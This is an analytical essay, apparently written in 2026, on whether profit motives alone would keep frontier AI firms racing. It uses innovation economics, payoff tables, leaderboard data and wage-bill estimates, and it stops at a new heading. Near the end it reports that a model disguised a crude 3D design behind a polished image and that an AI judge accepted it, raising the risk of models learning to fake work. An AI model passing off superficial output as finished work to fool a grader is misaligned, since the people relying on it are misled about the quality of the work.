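# Whether commercial incentives alone would sustain a race among frontier AI firms

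## What would it mean for commercial incentives alone to sustain an AI race?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few private companies, known as frontier developers, build most of them, at enormous cost. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models).

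American politicians often justify the speed of AI development by pointing to China. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to the newsletter article *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development that month because it would cost the country its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Competition among the companies themselves is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on a foreign government. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of lightly regulated companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor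 cash".

The two explanations lead to different policies. If fear of a rival state drives the race, an understanding between Washington and Beijing could ease it, and commentators such as Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, want the two governments to treat AI safety as a shared priority. If profit drives it, Anthropic would still be competing with Google even if the two governments settled every difference, and slowing down would take domestic law or an agreement among the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his plan for slowing AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments as separate steps, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

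Very likely both forces are at work. The useful question is therefore what would remain if one of them went away.

### Terms

A race here is a contest in which each developer invests more or moves faster because its rivals do. A company with no competitors might keep improving its models for years without being in a race. A state rival is a foreign government whose AI progress another government treats as a strategic threat. The term covers only governments, so a Chinese company that wins customers from an American one is a competitor, but that doesn't make it a state rival.

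Commercial incentive means expected profit or company value, including the losses a company avoids by not falling behind. A developer can therefore have a sound commercial reason to build a model that brings in little new revenue if it would otherwise lose existing customers.

"Alone" here means without a state rival. The people who run AI companies would still have motives besides profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its chief executive, Amodei, also has a reason for staying ahead that is neither profit nor national security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that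 a leading company can do more to move the rest of the industry toward safer practice, though he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Convictions of this kind would remain even if relations with China improved.

### The developers in late 2026

In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google (maker of Gemini) as the companies that until recently dominated frontier models for both consumers and businesses. Meta has Llama and SpaceX has Grok, but Pejic gives neither much weight in the market. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on models that other companies build. There are also Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose model release in January 2025 alarmed Washington.

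The relevant difference among the three leading firms is where their money comes from. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and reaches customers through products from search to smartphones, so it can fund new models from its other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI grew with money from outside investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in spring 2026, according to *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (Washington Examiner). It raised a good deal more when it sold shares to the public later that year. OpenAI remains private and loses money. In September it was seeking at least another $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

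Pejic thinks OpenAI's position is now so weak that only Anthropic and Google are still in contention. This is one commentator's forecast, and investors were still valuing OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars. Even if he is right, the two remaining firms would be enough for a race.

### A world without a state rival

Suppose governments stopped treating AI as a contest between nations. Washington and Beijing would see each other's AI companies much as most governments see foreign carmakers, as competitors for sales and jobs rather than a danger to the country. Governments would still buy AI and regulate it. But the United States would lose its security reason for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and the claim that any safety rule hands China the lead would no longer be persuasive. Some military demand would also disappear. The Department of War announced agreements with eight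 AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and a government with no AI rival would have less reason to rush such agreements.

Foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would remain if customers and private investors could sustain them. This is easy to overlook because "China" refers to both a government and a set of firms in most of the debate. Anthropic's warnings to investors mix the two. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's prospectus and lists a warning that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less-regulated regions innovate and grow faster. That concern about losing business would survive the end of state rivalry. The paper also lists a risk that comes from the rivalry and would fade with it, namely that Washington will restrict American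 companies' dealings with Chinese customers while Beijing limits access to American models.

If commercial incentives alone drove the race, commercial competition could intensify. Chinese developers could buy the best chips, American developers could sell in China, and both would face more competition at home.

A stronger version of the thought experiment removes the Chinese developers as well. American companies would then compete mainly with one another, and it is hard to predict whether their incentives to race would strengthen or weaken. They would have fewer competitors, but they would also keep more of what they earn, because some of the pressure on their prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including models from DeepSeek. Elgan counts distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the ways American advances reach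 China. Removing the Chinese developers would end their use of distillation, though other companies could still copy American models this way.

The milder version better fits the question, which is about states. The stronger version is a useful check because some Chinese companies may owe part of their strength to state support, which makes them hard to classify as purely commercial. If American developers would keep racing without any Chinese competitors, the answer does not depend on how one classifies DeepSeek.

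### What counts as "sustaining" the race

People who disagree about this question are often answering different versions of it. The least demanding version is whether frontier models would keep improving at any pace, and a much more demanding one is whether they would keep improving at today's speed. It can be true both that AI would plainly advance without China and that it would never advance this fast.

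Today's pace of AI development is itself changing. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that continues, a developer might maintain the present pace with less money than it now spends. Alternatively, the same money might produce faster progress, and every developer would feel obliged to pursue it. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus fits the second possibility. He says the company plans around recursive self-improvement and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

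Another case is a funding collapse, in which investors and lenders lose confidence and stop providing money. Pejic describes Anthropic and OpenAI, before Anthropic's share sale, as "just a single bear market away from falling behind". A collapse would affect Google less. A race might therefore continue with fewer companies and at a lower speed. In that case, the answer would be yes to the least demanding version of the question and no to the version about speed.

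### Four conditions

Whichever version is meant, the answer depends on four conditions. The prize has to be large enough, and developers have to be able to keep enough of it. They need money to cover the years between spending and earning. And they must not agree to stop or be required to by law.

A simple sum shows how these fit together. Let V be the value that a better model would create for its users, and s the captured share, the fraction of that value that the developer keeps as profit before development costs. Let L be the profit on existing customers that the developer would lose to rivals if it stood still, and C the cost of developing the model. Building it pays when

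sV + L > C.

In a hypothetical case, a model would cost $20 billion to develop and create $100 billion of value, of which the developer would keep a tenth. Counting only new profit, the project loses $10 billion. But if the developer would lose $15 billion in business by standing still, building the model leaves it $5 billion better off than not building it. Avoiding such losses can sustain a race for a long time.

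State rivalry adds another term, G, which is its net effect on a developer's profits. Defense contracts and political protection from regulation raise G, and the loss of the Chinese market lowers it, so even its sign is debatable. The counterfactual sets G to zero. The stronger version, which also removes Chinese developers, lowers L and raises s as well.

Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market before its share sale. An addressable market is what a company would take in if every conceivable customer bought, so the figure is a ceiling on revenue, not a forecast of profit. In a January 2026 essay that Quartz covered, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". He evidently believes that this much money can distort the judgment of people in his position.

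The captured share is harder to estimate because it depends on how long a lead lasts and how much it is worth. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. Furman was discussing the contest between the United States and China, but the point also applies to companies, since a developer has less reason to spend money on being first where it would lose little by being second.

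Having enough cash is a separate condition because a firm must pay the cost C long before it receives the return sV. A project that is well worth doing can still fail if the firm runs out of money first. Google and OpenAI differ most on this condition.

An agreement changes L, because if every developer stands still together, none loses customers to the others. In the invented example, the project then no longer pays. Most proposals ask for much less than standing still. Amodei asks for "pacing", which means developing capability more slowly than a company could, so that safety work has time to keep up. Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace alone. The companies did sign the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to controls and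 outside audits. Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead while policing themselves.

The versions of the question depend on these conditions to different degrees. For progress to continue, the sum must be positive at some level of spending, perhaps far below the present one, while for progress to continue at today's speed, it must be positive at today's level. A funding collapse leaves the sum unchanged but takes away the cash.

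### Why no experiment can settle it

Nobody can observe directly whether AI companies would keep racing without the rivalry between the United States and China, because that rivalry has not ended. The two governments drew closer in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Steady spending that autumn would be weak evidence that commercial incentives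 alone sustain the race, since developers commit to data centers years ahead.

The order of past events helps only slightly in judging whether commercial incentives alone would sustain a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and American companies were competing hard well before January 2025, when Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called DeepSeek AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026). That alarm therefore did not start the commercial competition. But the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so the commercial race and the contest between states developed at almost the same time.

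The remaining evidence is indirect and uneven in quality, and executives' public statements are the weakest of it. Amodei calls commercial competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real", and in the same essay gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. He may well believe both, but his statements don't show which one drives his company's decisions. Executives also benefit from arguing that China could build AI first, because the argument helps them resist regulation.

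What a company tells investors deserves more weight, since securities law punishes false statements in a prospectus. But lawyers fill the risk section with every threat they can think of, so a rival's name there does not show that the rival changed any decision. Budgets and contracts are better evidence still, because they record who pays for frontier models and what the buyers want them for. Economic theory can show when competition makes a company spend more on improving its product and when it makes the effort pointless. In other industries, companies have fought expensive technological contests with no foreign government involved, although none of those companies was building a product that could take over the research behind it.

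## Why would a profit-seeking firm keep improving a model that already sells?

A company with a popular model could stop development, save the cost of a successor, and keep earning money from its customers for a while. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it can earn if it does not. Rivals can reduce the profit from investing, because the firm may have to share the market for the better product, but they can also make the firm lose much more if it doesn't invest. Which effect is larger depends on details of the market, some of which are observable for AI.

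### The monopolist's reason to wait

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist protected from new entrants gains less from a cheaper production method than an inventor who licenses it to an industry of many competing firms. If the invention makes the old method useless, either owner could earn the same profit from it, P′. But the monopolist gives up the profit P it was already earning with the old method, so it gains only P′ − P, while the inventor had no such profit to lose and gains all of P′.

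The monopolist also gains less from a smaller invention. A cost reduction is worth the saving per unit times the units sold, and a monopolist sells fewer because it restricts output to keep the price high. Economists call the loss of existing profit the replacement effect.

In an invented example, a monopolist earns $22 billion from its current AI model. A better model would raise that to $26 billion but cost $6 billion to develop. The monopolist would be spending $6 billion to gain $4 billion, so it keeps the old model.

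Arrow was writing about production methods, whereas a better AI model is a new product. Gilbert explains that the replacement effect is less decisive for products because a monopolist can sell the old version alongside the new one and charge more to the customers who want the new one most. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a market in which a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a firm facing one competitor, if the new product is better than the old one. According to Gilbert, competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive when firms already compete hard over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete. Both conditions fit AI fairly well, although developers sell cheaper models alongside their best ones.

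### Two firms and one upgrade

Now suppose two firms with equally good models share the market and earn 10 each. The upgrade still costs 6. If only one firm upgrades, it grosses 20 and leaves its rival with 2. If both upgrade, each grosses 12. The middle column of the table shows what they have left after paying for the upgrade.

| | Customers switch readily | Customers mostly stay |
|---|---|---|
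| Neither upgrades | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one upgrades | 14 for the upgrader, 2 for its rival | 7 for the upgrader, 8 for its rival |
| Both upgrade | 6 each | 6 each |

A firm does better by upgrading whether its rival stands still (14 instead of 10) or upgrades too (6 instead of 2). So both firms upgrade, and each ends up with 6 when both could have had 10 by standing still. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Together the firms spend 12 to raise their combined earnings before upgrade costs by 4, and the monopolist would not spend even 6 for that gain.

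When a rival upgrades, a firm's own upgrade also satisfies sV + L > C, meaning that new profit (sV) plus avoided losses (L) exceeds the cost of development (C). The firm gains 2 in new profit and avoids losing 8, for a total benefit of 10 at a cost of 6.

In the right-hand column, a firm that upgrades alone grosses only 13, and its rival keeps 8. After paying for the upgrade, the first firm has 7, which is less than the 10 it had before. If the rival also upgrades, it is left with 6, when it could have kept 8 by doing nothing. Neither firm upgrades, and the race stops. The only change is that fewer customers move to the better model. The upgrade costs the same as before, and two upgraded firms would still gross 12 each.

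With these costs, a firm will upgrade regardless of what its rival does if a lone upgrader grosses more than 16 and a firm left behind keeps less than 6. If only the reward for leading is large enough, one firm upgrades and the other doesn't. If only the penalty for falling behind is large enough, each firm upgrades only if it expects the other to. An agreement not to upgrade is most likely to hold in this last case, because a firm that trusted its rival to comply would have no reason to break it.

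### Upgrading to keep a newcomer out

Arrow's monopolist faced no challenger. In 1982 Gilbert and the economist David Newbery added one that could win the patent on the new technology. Suppose in the example that a newcomer could build the better model, gross 20 and leave the old monopolist with 2. The upgrade is worth 20 to the newcomer but 24 to the monopolist, which will earn 26 if it gets the better model first and 2 if it does not. The monopolist refused to spend 6 for a gain of 4, but it will now spend far more than 6 to avoid losing its position.

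The reasoning holds whenever a monopolist would earn more than two competitors combined. But it rests on strong assumptions, as Gilbert acknowledges in his survey. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, the patent must shut out everyone else, and there must be no other way into the market. AI meets none of these conditions well. Several companies have built comparable models, and a larger budget does not guarantee a better one.

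Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse the result. If nobody knows when a breakthrough will come, and it will make the old product worthless, the incumbent invests less than the challenger because it is still earning money from the old product and is in less of a hurry. When the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, however, the incumbent may again invest more, and Gilbert mentions numerical examples in which it invests at over twice the challenger's rate. An established AI company therefore has good reason to respond to a challenger, but we can't tell from theory alone whether it will outspend one.

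### Does another rival make each firm try harder?

So far each firm has made a single decision, whether to upgrade. Patent-race models also ask how hard firms try. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined identical firms competing for one prize, which goes to the first to make a discovery. Each firm invests an amount x at the start, and this buys a constant chance of success, h(x), in each unit of time. Let W be the value of the prize, r the interest rate and a the combined success rate of all the rivals. A firm's expected profit is then

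W·h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x.

A new rival lowers each existing firm's chance of making the discovery first, but the firm pays for its research whether or not it wins. Loury found that each firm therefore invests less as the number of firms grows. The discovery still tends to come sooner, because the additional firms more than make up for each firm's lower investment.

A year later Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, in a paper that reused Loury's title, and reversed his result about effort. Their firms pay a fixed cost F to enter and then pay x continuously, as a company pays salaries, until someone makes the discovery. Expected profit becomes

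(W·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F.

Each firm now tries harder when it has more rivals. To see why, let J be the value of still being in the race, which is the fraction in that formula. Lee and Wilde's condition for the best level of effort can be rearranged as

h′(x)·(W − J) = 1,

where h′(x) is the extra chance of success that one more dollar of spending buys. Success is worth W, but it ends a race that was itself worth J, so the firm really gains W − J by winning. Another rival makes staying in the race less valuable. J falls, the gain from winning now rises, and more effort pays.

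AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. They sign contracts for data centers years in advance, much as Loury's firms pay at the start, but they can adjust their hiring and some of their rented compute as they go. Unlike the investment Loury's firms make, the chips can still serve customers or train the next model if a rival releases a better one first. Lee and Wilde's version, in which firms spend as they go, is probably the closer fit for the work on any single model.

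Under either assumption, more firms mean earlier discovery. If Chinese developers disappeared along with the state rivalry, these models imply that overall progress would slow, whether each remaining firm tried harder or less hard than before. But *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that most existing models assume either that the winner takes everything or that firms innovate only once. Neither assumption is true of AI, where the maker of the second-best model still has customers and can hope to be first next time.

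### When a laggard gives up

In Loury's model, as in Lee and Wilde's, past work gives a firm no advantage, so no firm is ever ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which experience does give an advantage. In its simplest case, two firms have the same costs, one starts slightly earlier, and a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize would cover the research costs of one firm, but not those of two firms that both keep going to the end.

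The later firm then drops out immediately, however small the other's head start. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The leader would never quit after that, so the later firm, still facing a loss, would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm doesn't begin, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

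This changes if a laggard can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen when research comes in stages, so that a lucky laggard completes a stage first, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so that the laggard catches up before the leader can respond. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) recounts that Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a similar contest in 1987, a two-firm patent race they called a tug-of-war. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that research on two-stage races also finds that firms are most willing to increase their effort when they are close together.

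Economists disagree about which firm then tries harder. In many of these models the leader does, because completing a stage brings the prize closer. But Ulrich Doraszelski found in 2003 that a leader with a large stock of knowledge may reduce its effort and rely on what it has already learned, while the follower spends more to catch up.

A laggard's prospects also depend on how much it can learn from the leader. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) explains that a leading firm's extra research makes a laggard's research less effective when the leader can keep its results to itself, but more effective when results spread through imitation, reverse engineering and people changing jobs. AI developers have trouble keeping their methods secret, and rivals can use distillation, so a firm that falls behind has some reason to keep going. Recursive self-improvement could weaken that reason.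 If the developer with the best model keeps it for internal use, a small lead might grow until rivals give up. That possibility also gives firms that are still nearly level a stronger reason to race now.

### How much competition is too much?

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries and found that firms innovated most, as measured by patents, where competition was moderate, and less where it was weak or very strong.

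In their explanation, tougher competition reduces the profits of firms that are level with each other. This makes getting ahead more attractive, but it also reduces what a laggard would earn by drawing level. In the example, suppose a price war halves the earnings of tied firms, to 5 each with the old model and 6 each with the new one. A lone upgrader still grosses 20 and leaves its rival with 2. Pulling ahead now adds 15 to a firm's gross earnings, up from 10. Catching up adds only 4 and costs 6, so one firm upgrades and the other stays behind.

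*Research Joint Ventures* (2022) reaches a similar result in a model where firms choose among many research projects. As competition intensifies, the range of projects that only one firm invests in widens. A price war among AI companies could therefore leave fewer firms in the race, even though it gives the remaining leader a stronger incentive to stay ahead.

Results from other industries are mixed, but for new products Gilbert finds some evidence that competition promotes innovation and little evidence that monopoly does.

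In the extreme case where two firms sell identical products and compete the price down to cost, the second firm to develop the product would earn nothing from it, so it should not invest at all. Yet AI companies keep building models to match those of their rivals. They must expect their models to be different enough to earn a margin, expect to be ahead next time, or have reasons other than profit.

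### What leaderboards show about AI developers

Raman, Fang and Chen studied this competition in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (November 2026). LM Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, asks people to choose between two models' answers and turns their votes into ratings. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of comparisons.

In one model of this competition, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. It tries to maximize its win rate against other developers' models, minus the cost of the investment. Since every win for one developer is a loss for another, the average win rate is always one half, however much they spend. The developers are therefore competing only for position, and as a group they would be better off spending less.

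The researchers also prove that gaps between developers close over time if returns to investment diminish and a developer that trails in some capability can still improve it at a rate related to the size of its gap. Developers may still differ, because each may find different capabilities cheaper to improve.

Raman and colleagues analyzed LM Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next release. The relationship held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to analyze, and measurement noise alone did not seem to explain it.

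The top of the leaderboard became much more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so the crowding did not come only from the same companies releasing more models. Still, in 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

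These findings fit the models in which laggards keep trying because they can catch up, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A developer that gave up would stop releasing models and would not be among the 12, so the sample overrepresents those that stayed in the race. Ratings may also bunch together because voters can't tell good answers apart on ordinary questions, even where the models differ on harder work. The researchers also say their data cannot establish that leaderboard competition caused the convergence.

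More evidence about the rewards comes from the researchers' usage data for OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader accounted for 70 percent of the usage that the researchers could match to ratings. Yet usage also became less concentrated among developers. The effective number of developers, which gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose to 2.7 times its starting level between January 2025 and August 2026.

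In terms of the two-firm example, the penalty for falling well behind seems large, while the reward for being slightly ahead may be modest. That would put AI closer to the case in which each firm upgrades because it expects the others to. This inference is tentative because the OpenRouter data cover only part of the world's AI traffic and measure usage, not profit. Some of that traffic also goes to models that software selects automatically, and OpenRouter's customers can probably switch more easily than a company that has built its systems around one supplier.

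### When a rival forces the pace

In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. The account comes from four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

OpenAI could not have developed the underlying model in two weeks, so the rumor changed only the release date. But the early release had large consequences, because ChatGPT's success brought other companies and their money into the race. Anthropic hadn't released anything yet, so OpenAI was reacting to a product it only believed was coming. A company that cannot see its rivals' progress may well rush to counter a threat that turns out to be small.

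Google's response to ChatGPT fits the theory of the threatened incumbent. Google had built conversational models but had not released one widely, and it had a very profitable search business to protect. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and the following February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Caution about errors was probably one reason Google had not released a chatbot earlier, so the replacement effect only partly explains the delay.

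Three years later the positions were reversed. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising. This is perhaps the clearest case of a company investing to avoid a loss, because Altman delayed a new source of revenue to defend the existing product.

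By 2026 such reactions had become routine. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, which runs the LM Arena ratings, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa". He has an interest in making the contest seem exciting, since his company ranks the contestants. Still, even the companies' plans to sell shares followed the same pattern. Advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later.

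Each of these decisions makes sense without reference to a foreign government. But they concern timing and priorities, and do not show how much less each company would have spent without its rivals.

### Motives other than profit

Economists have long known that inventors want more than money. Arrow mentioned prestige as a possible motive for managers who do not receive the full reward of their decisions, and he stressed nonfinancial motives in university research. Founders' beliefs also matter at AI companies. For example, Amodei's safety argument for staying ahead would still apply if second place were more profitable.

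Prestige and profit are often hard to separate, even within one decision. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted to list its shares first, partly to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. They also had a financial reason, because the first company to list could set the pattern for how frontier developers report their finances, as Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Reuters. The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft.

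Recruitment is closer to an ordinary commercial motive. Researchers who want to work on the best models may leave a company that falls behind, and losing them makes its next model take longer to build and more expensive. Reuters found that Anthropic's rapid growth had demoralized some employees at OpenAI, whose chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, tried to reassure them in internal messages. If keeping such researchers protects future profits, the cost of losing them belongs in L, the loss from standing still.

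A founder's convictions can keep a race going when profit would not. In the version of the example where customers mostly stay, neither firm upgrades for profit alone. But suppose each founder values having the newest model as much as 5 of profit. If the rival doesn't upgrade, upgrading is now worth 12 to a founder (7 in profit plus 5), against 10 for standing still. If the rival does upgrade, matching it is worth 11 (6 plus 5), against 8 for falling behind. Both firms therefore upgrade and earn a profit of 6 each, instead of the 10 each would earn if neither did.

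Two firms racing only for money would earn the same profits if customers switched readily, so an outsider who saw only the spending and the results could not tell the two cases apart. Information about customers would help, because it would show whether a firm that stood still would have lost much business. A dispute between the founder and shareholders over funding would also help. In the version driven by conviction, shareholders would earn 10 if both firms stood still, and even if the rival upgraded, they would earn more if their own firm stood still. They would have good reason to refuse to pay for the next model, so the founder would need either control of the company or investors who shared the conviction.

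## What is automating knowledge work worth, and what does it cost?

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information, analysis, text, code or decisions. The total wages paid for it give a rough measure of the value that better AI models could create. That total would justify almost any level of spending if AI could do most of the work and developers could keep most of the savings, but neither condition holds yet.

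### The wage bill

No official statistic covers knowledge work as a category, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average pay by occupation. Its May 2023 survey covered about 152 million jobs with average pay of roughly $65,500, or about $10 trillion a year. Managers earned about $1.4 trillion of that. Business and financial specialists earned about $0.9 trillion, and so did office and administrative staff. Adding computing, engineering, science, law, and arts and media brings the total to about $4.5 trillion. This count leaves out teachers, doctors, nurses and salespeople, who also do some knowledge work, as well as benefits, which add about two-fifths to wages.

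Figures for the world are rougher. The International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of the world's income goes to labor, including the labor of the self-employed. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so labor received between $55 trillion and $60 trillion. Nobody publishes knowledge workers' share of that, but if it was a third, they were paid a little under $20 trillion. A round figure of $10 trillion is about twice the pay of American knowledge workers and about half of this guess for the world.

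### From wages to developers' profit

Let W be the wage bill, a the share of that work that AI takes over, p the price of the AI as a fraction of the wages it replaces, and g the developers' gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying to run the models. Developers' yearly gross profit is then

W × a × p × g.

Suppose AI takes over 20 percent of $10 trillion of work, or $2 trillion. If employers pay AI developers a tenth of the old wages, the developers receive $200 billion. At a gross margin of 50 percent, they keep $100 billion, from which they must pay for developing new models. The table changes one input at a time.

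| Input | Low value | Gross profit | High value | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill ($10 trillion) | $4.5 trillion | $45 billion | $20 trillion | $200 billion |
| Share automated (20%) | 5% | $25 billion | 50% | $250 billion |
| AI price (10% of wages) | 2% | $20 billion | 30% | $300 billion |
| Gross margin (50%) | 30% | $60 billion | 70% | $140 billion |

Multiplying the four low values gives $1.35 billion a year, and multiplying the four high values gives $2.1 trillion. The formula is useful for seeing which assumptions a large estimate requires, but the range is too wide for a forecast. The formula leaves out work that nobody pays people to do now, such as research that would be too expensive with human staff.

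Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Three companies spending at that rate would need $120 billion a year. With the other inputs unchanged, AI would have to automate 24 percent of the work to cover it. This slightly overstates the break-even share because some of that compute serves customers and is already counted in the gross margin, but it also leaves out salaries, which would raise the share. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If all three companies' spending quadrupled once more, the break-even share would be 96 percent.

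A broader measure of spending gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. Developers' gross profit would cover that only if AI did nearly 90 percent of the work at a tenth of the wage, or about 30 percent at three-tenths of the wage. But much of this equipment serves other purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

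The profit a single new model adds by automating more work can be smaller than the existing profit it protects. In the example, a model that raised the automated share from 20 to 22 percent would add $10 billion a year to the whole industry's gross profit. A developer with a third of the market already earns about $33 billion a year in gross profit, and it could lose much of that to a rival with a better model.

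### How much innovators usually keep

In the example, developers keep 5 percent of the wages their models replace, which is a larger share than innovators have usually kept. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus reasoned that profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the gains from better technology, and that prices would fall if they didn't. He estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

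In the example, work that used to cost $2 trillion in wages costs $100 billion to run on AI, so society saves $1.9 trillion. If developers captured 2.2 percent of that, they would receive about $42 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, and some companies did far better. He also counted only profit above a normal return on investment. By his measure, a developer that recovered its costs and earned an ordinary return would capture nothing, but it would still have reason to invest.

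### Developing the ability

A developer pays once to give a model a new ability. It pays for compute, both for training and for the many experiments that come first, and for researchers to run them. It also pays for examples of good work from people who know the job, and for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

Expert material is expensive because few people can produce it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and graded the 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations (Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) worked with 14 specialized data companies to produce just 206 test tasks in fields such as chip design and law. Training a model for the same jobs takes similar expertise, and probably much more of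 it than testing does.

Scoring the work can be as hard as doing it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human evaluators of freelance projects with an AI judge. The researchers calibrated the judge on older models, then gave it work by two newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. A model trained with such a judge could learn to produce convincing fakes, so developers still need people to do some of the scoring for this kind of work.

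A developer can spread the cost of creating an AI ability over every customer who uses it. An ability that cost $1 billion to create would add $10 to the cost of each task if it were used for 100 million tasks, but $1,000 if it were used for only one million. Developers therefore have good reason to start with skills that many employers need, such as programming, and less reason to pay for training in a small specialty.

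### The cost of a finished task

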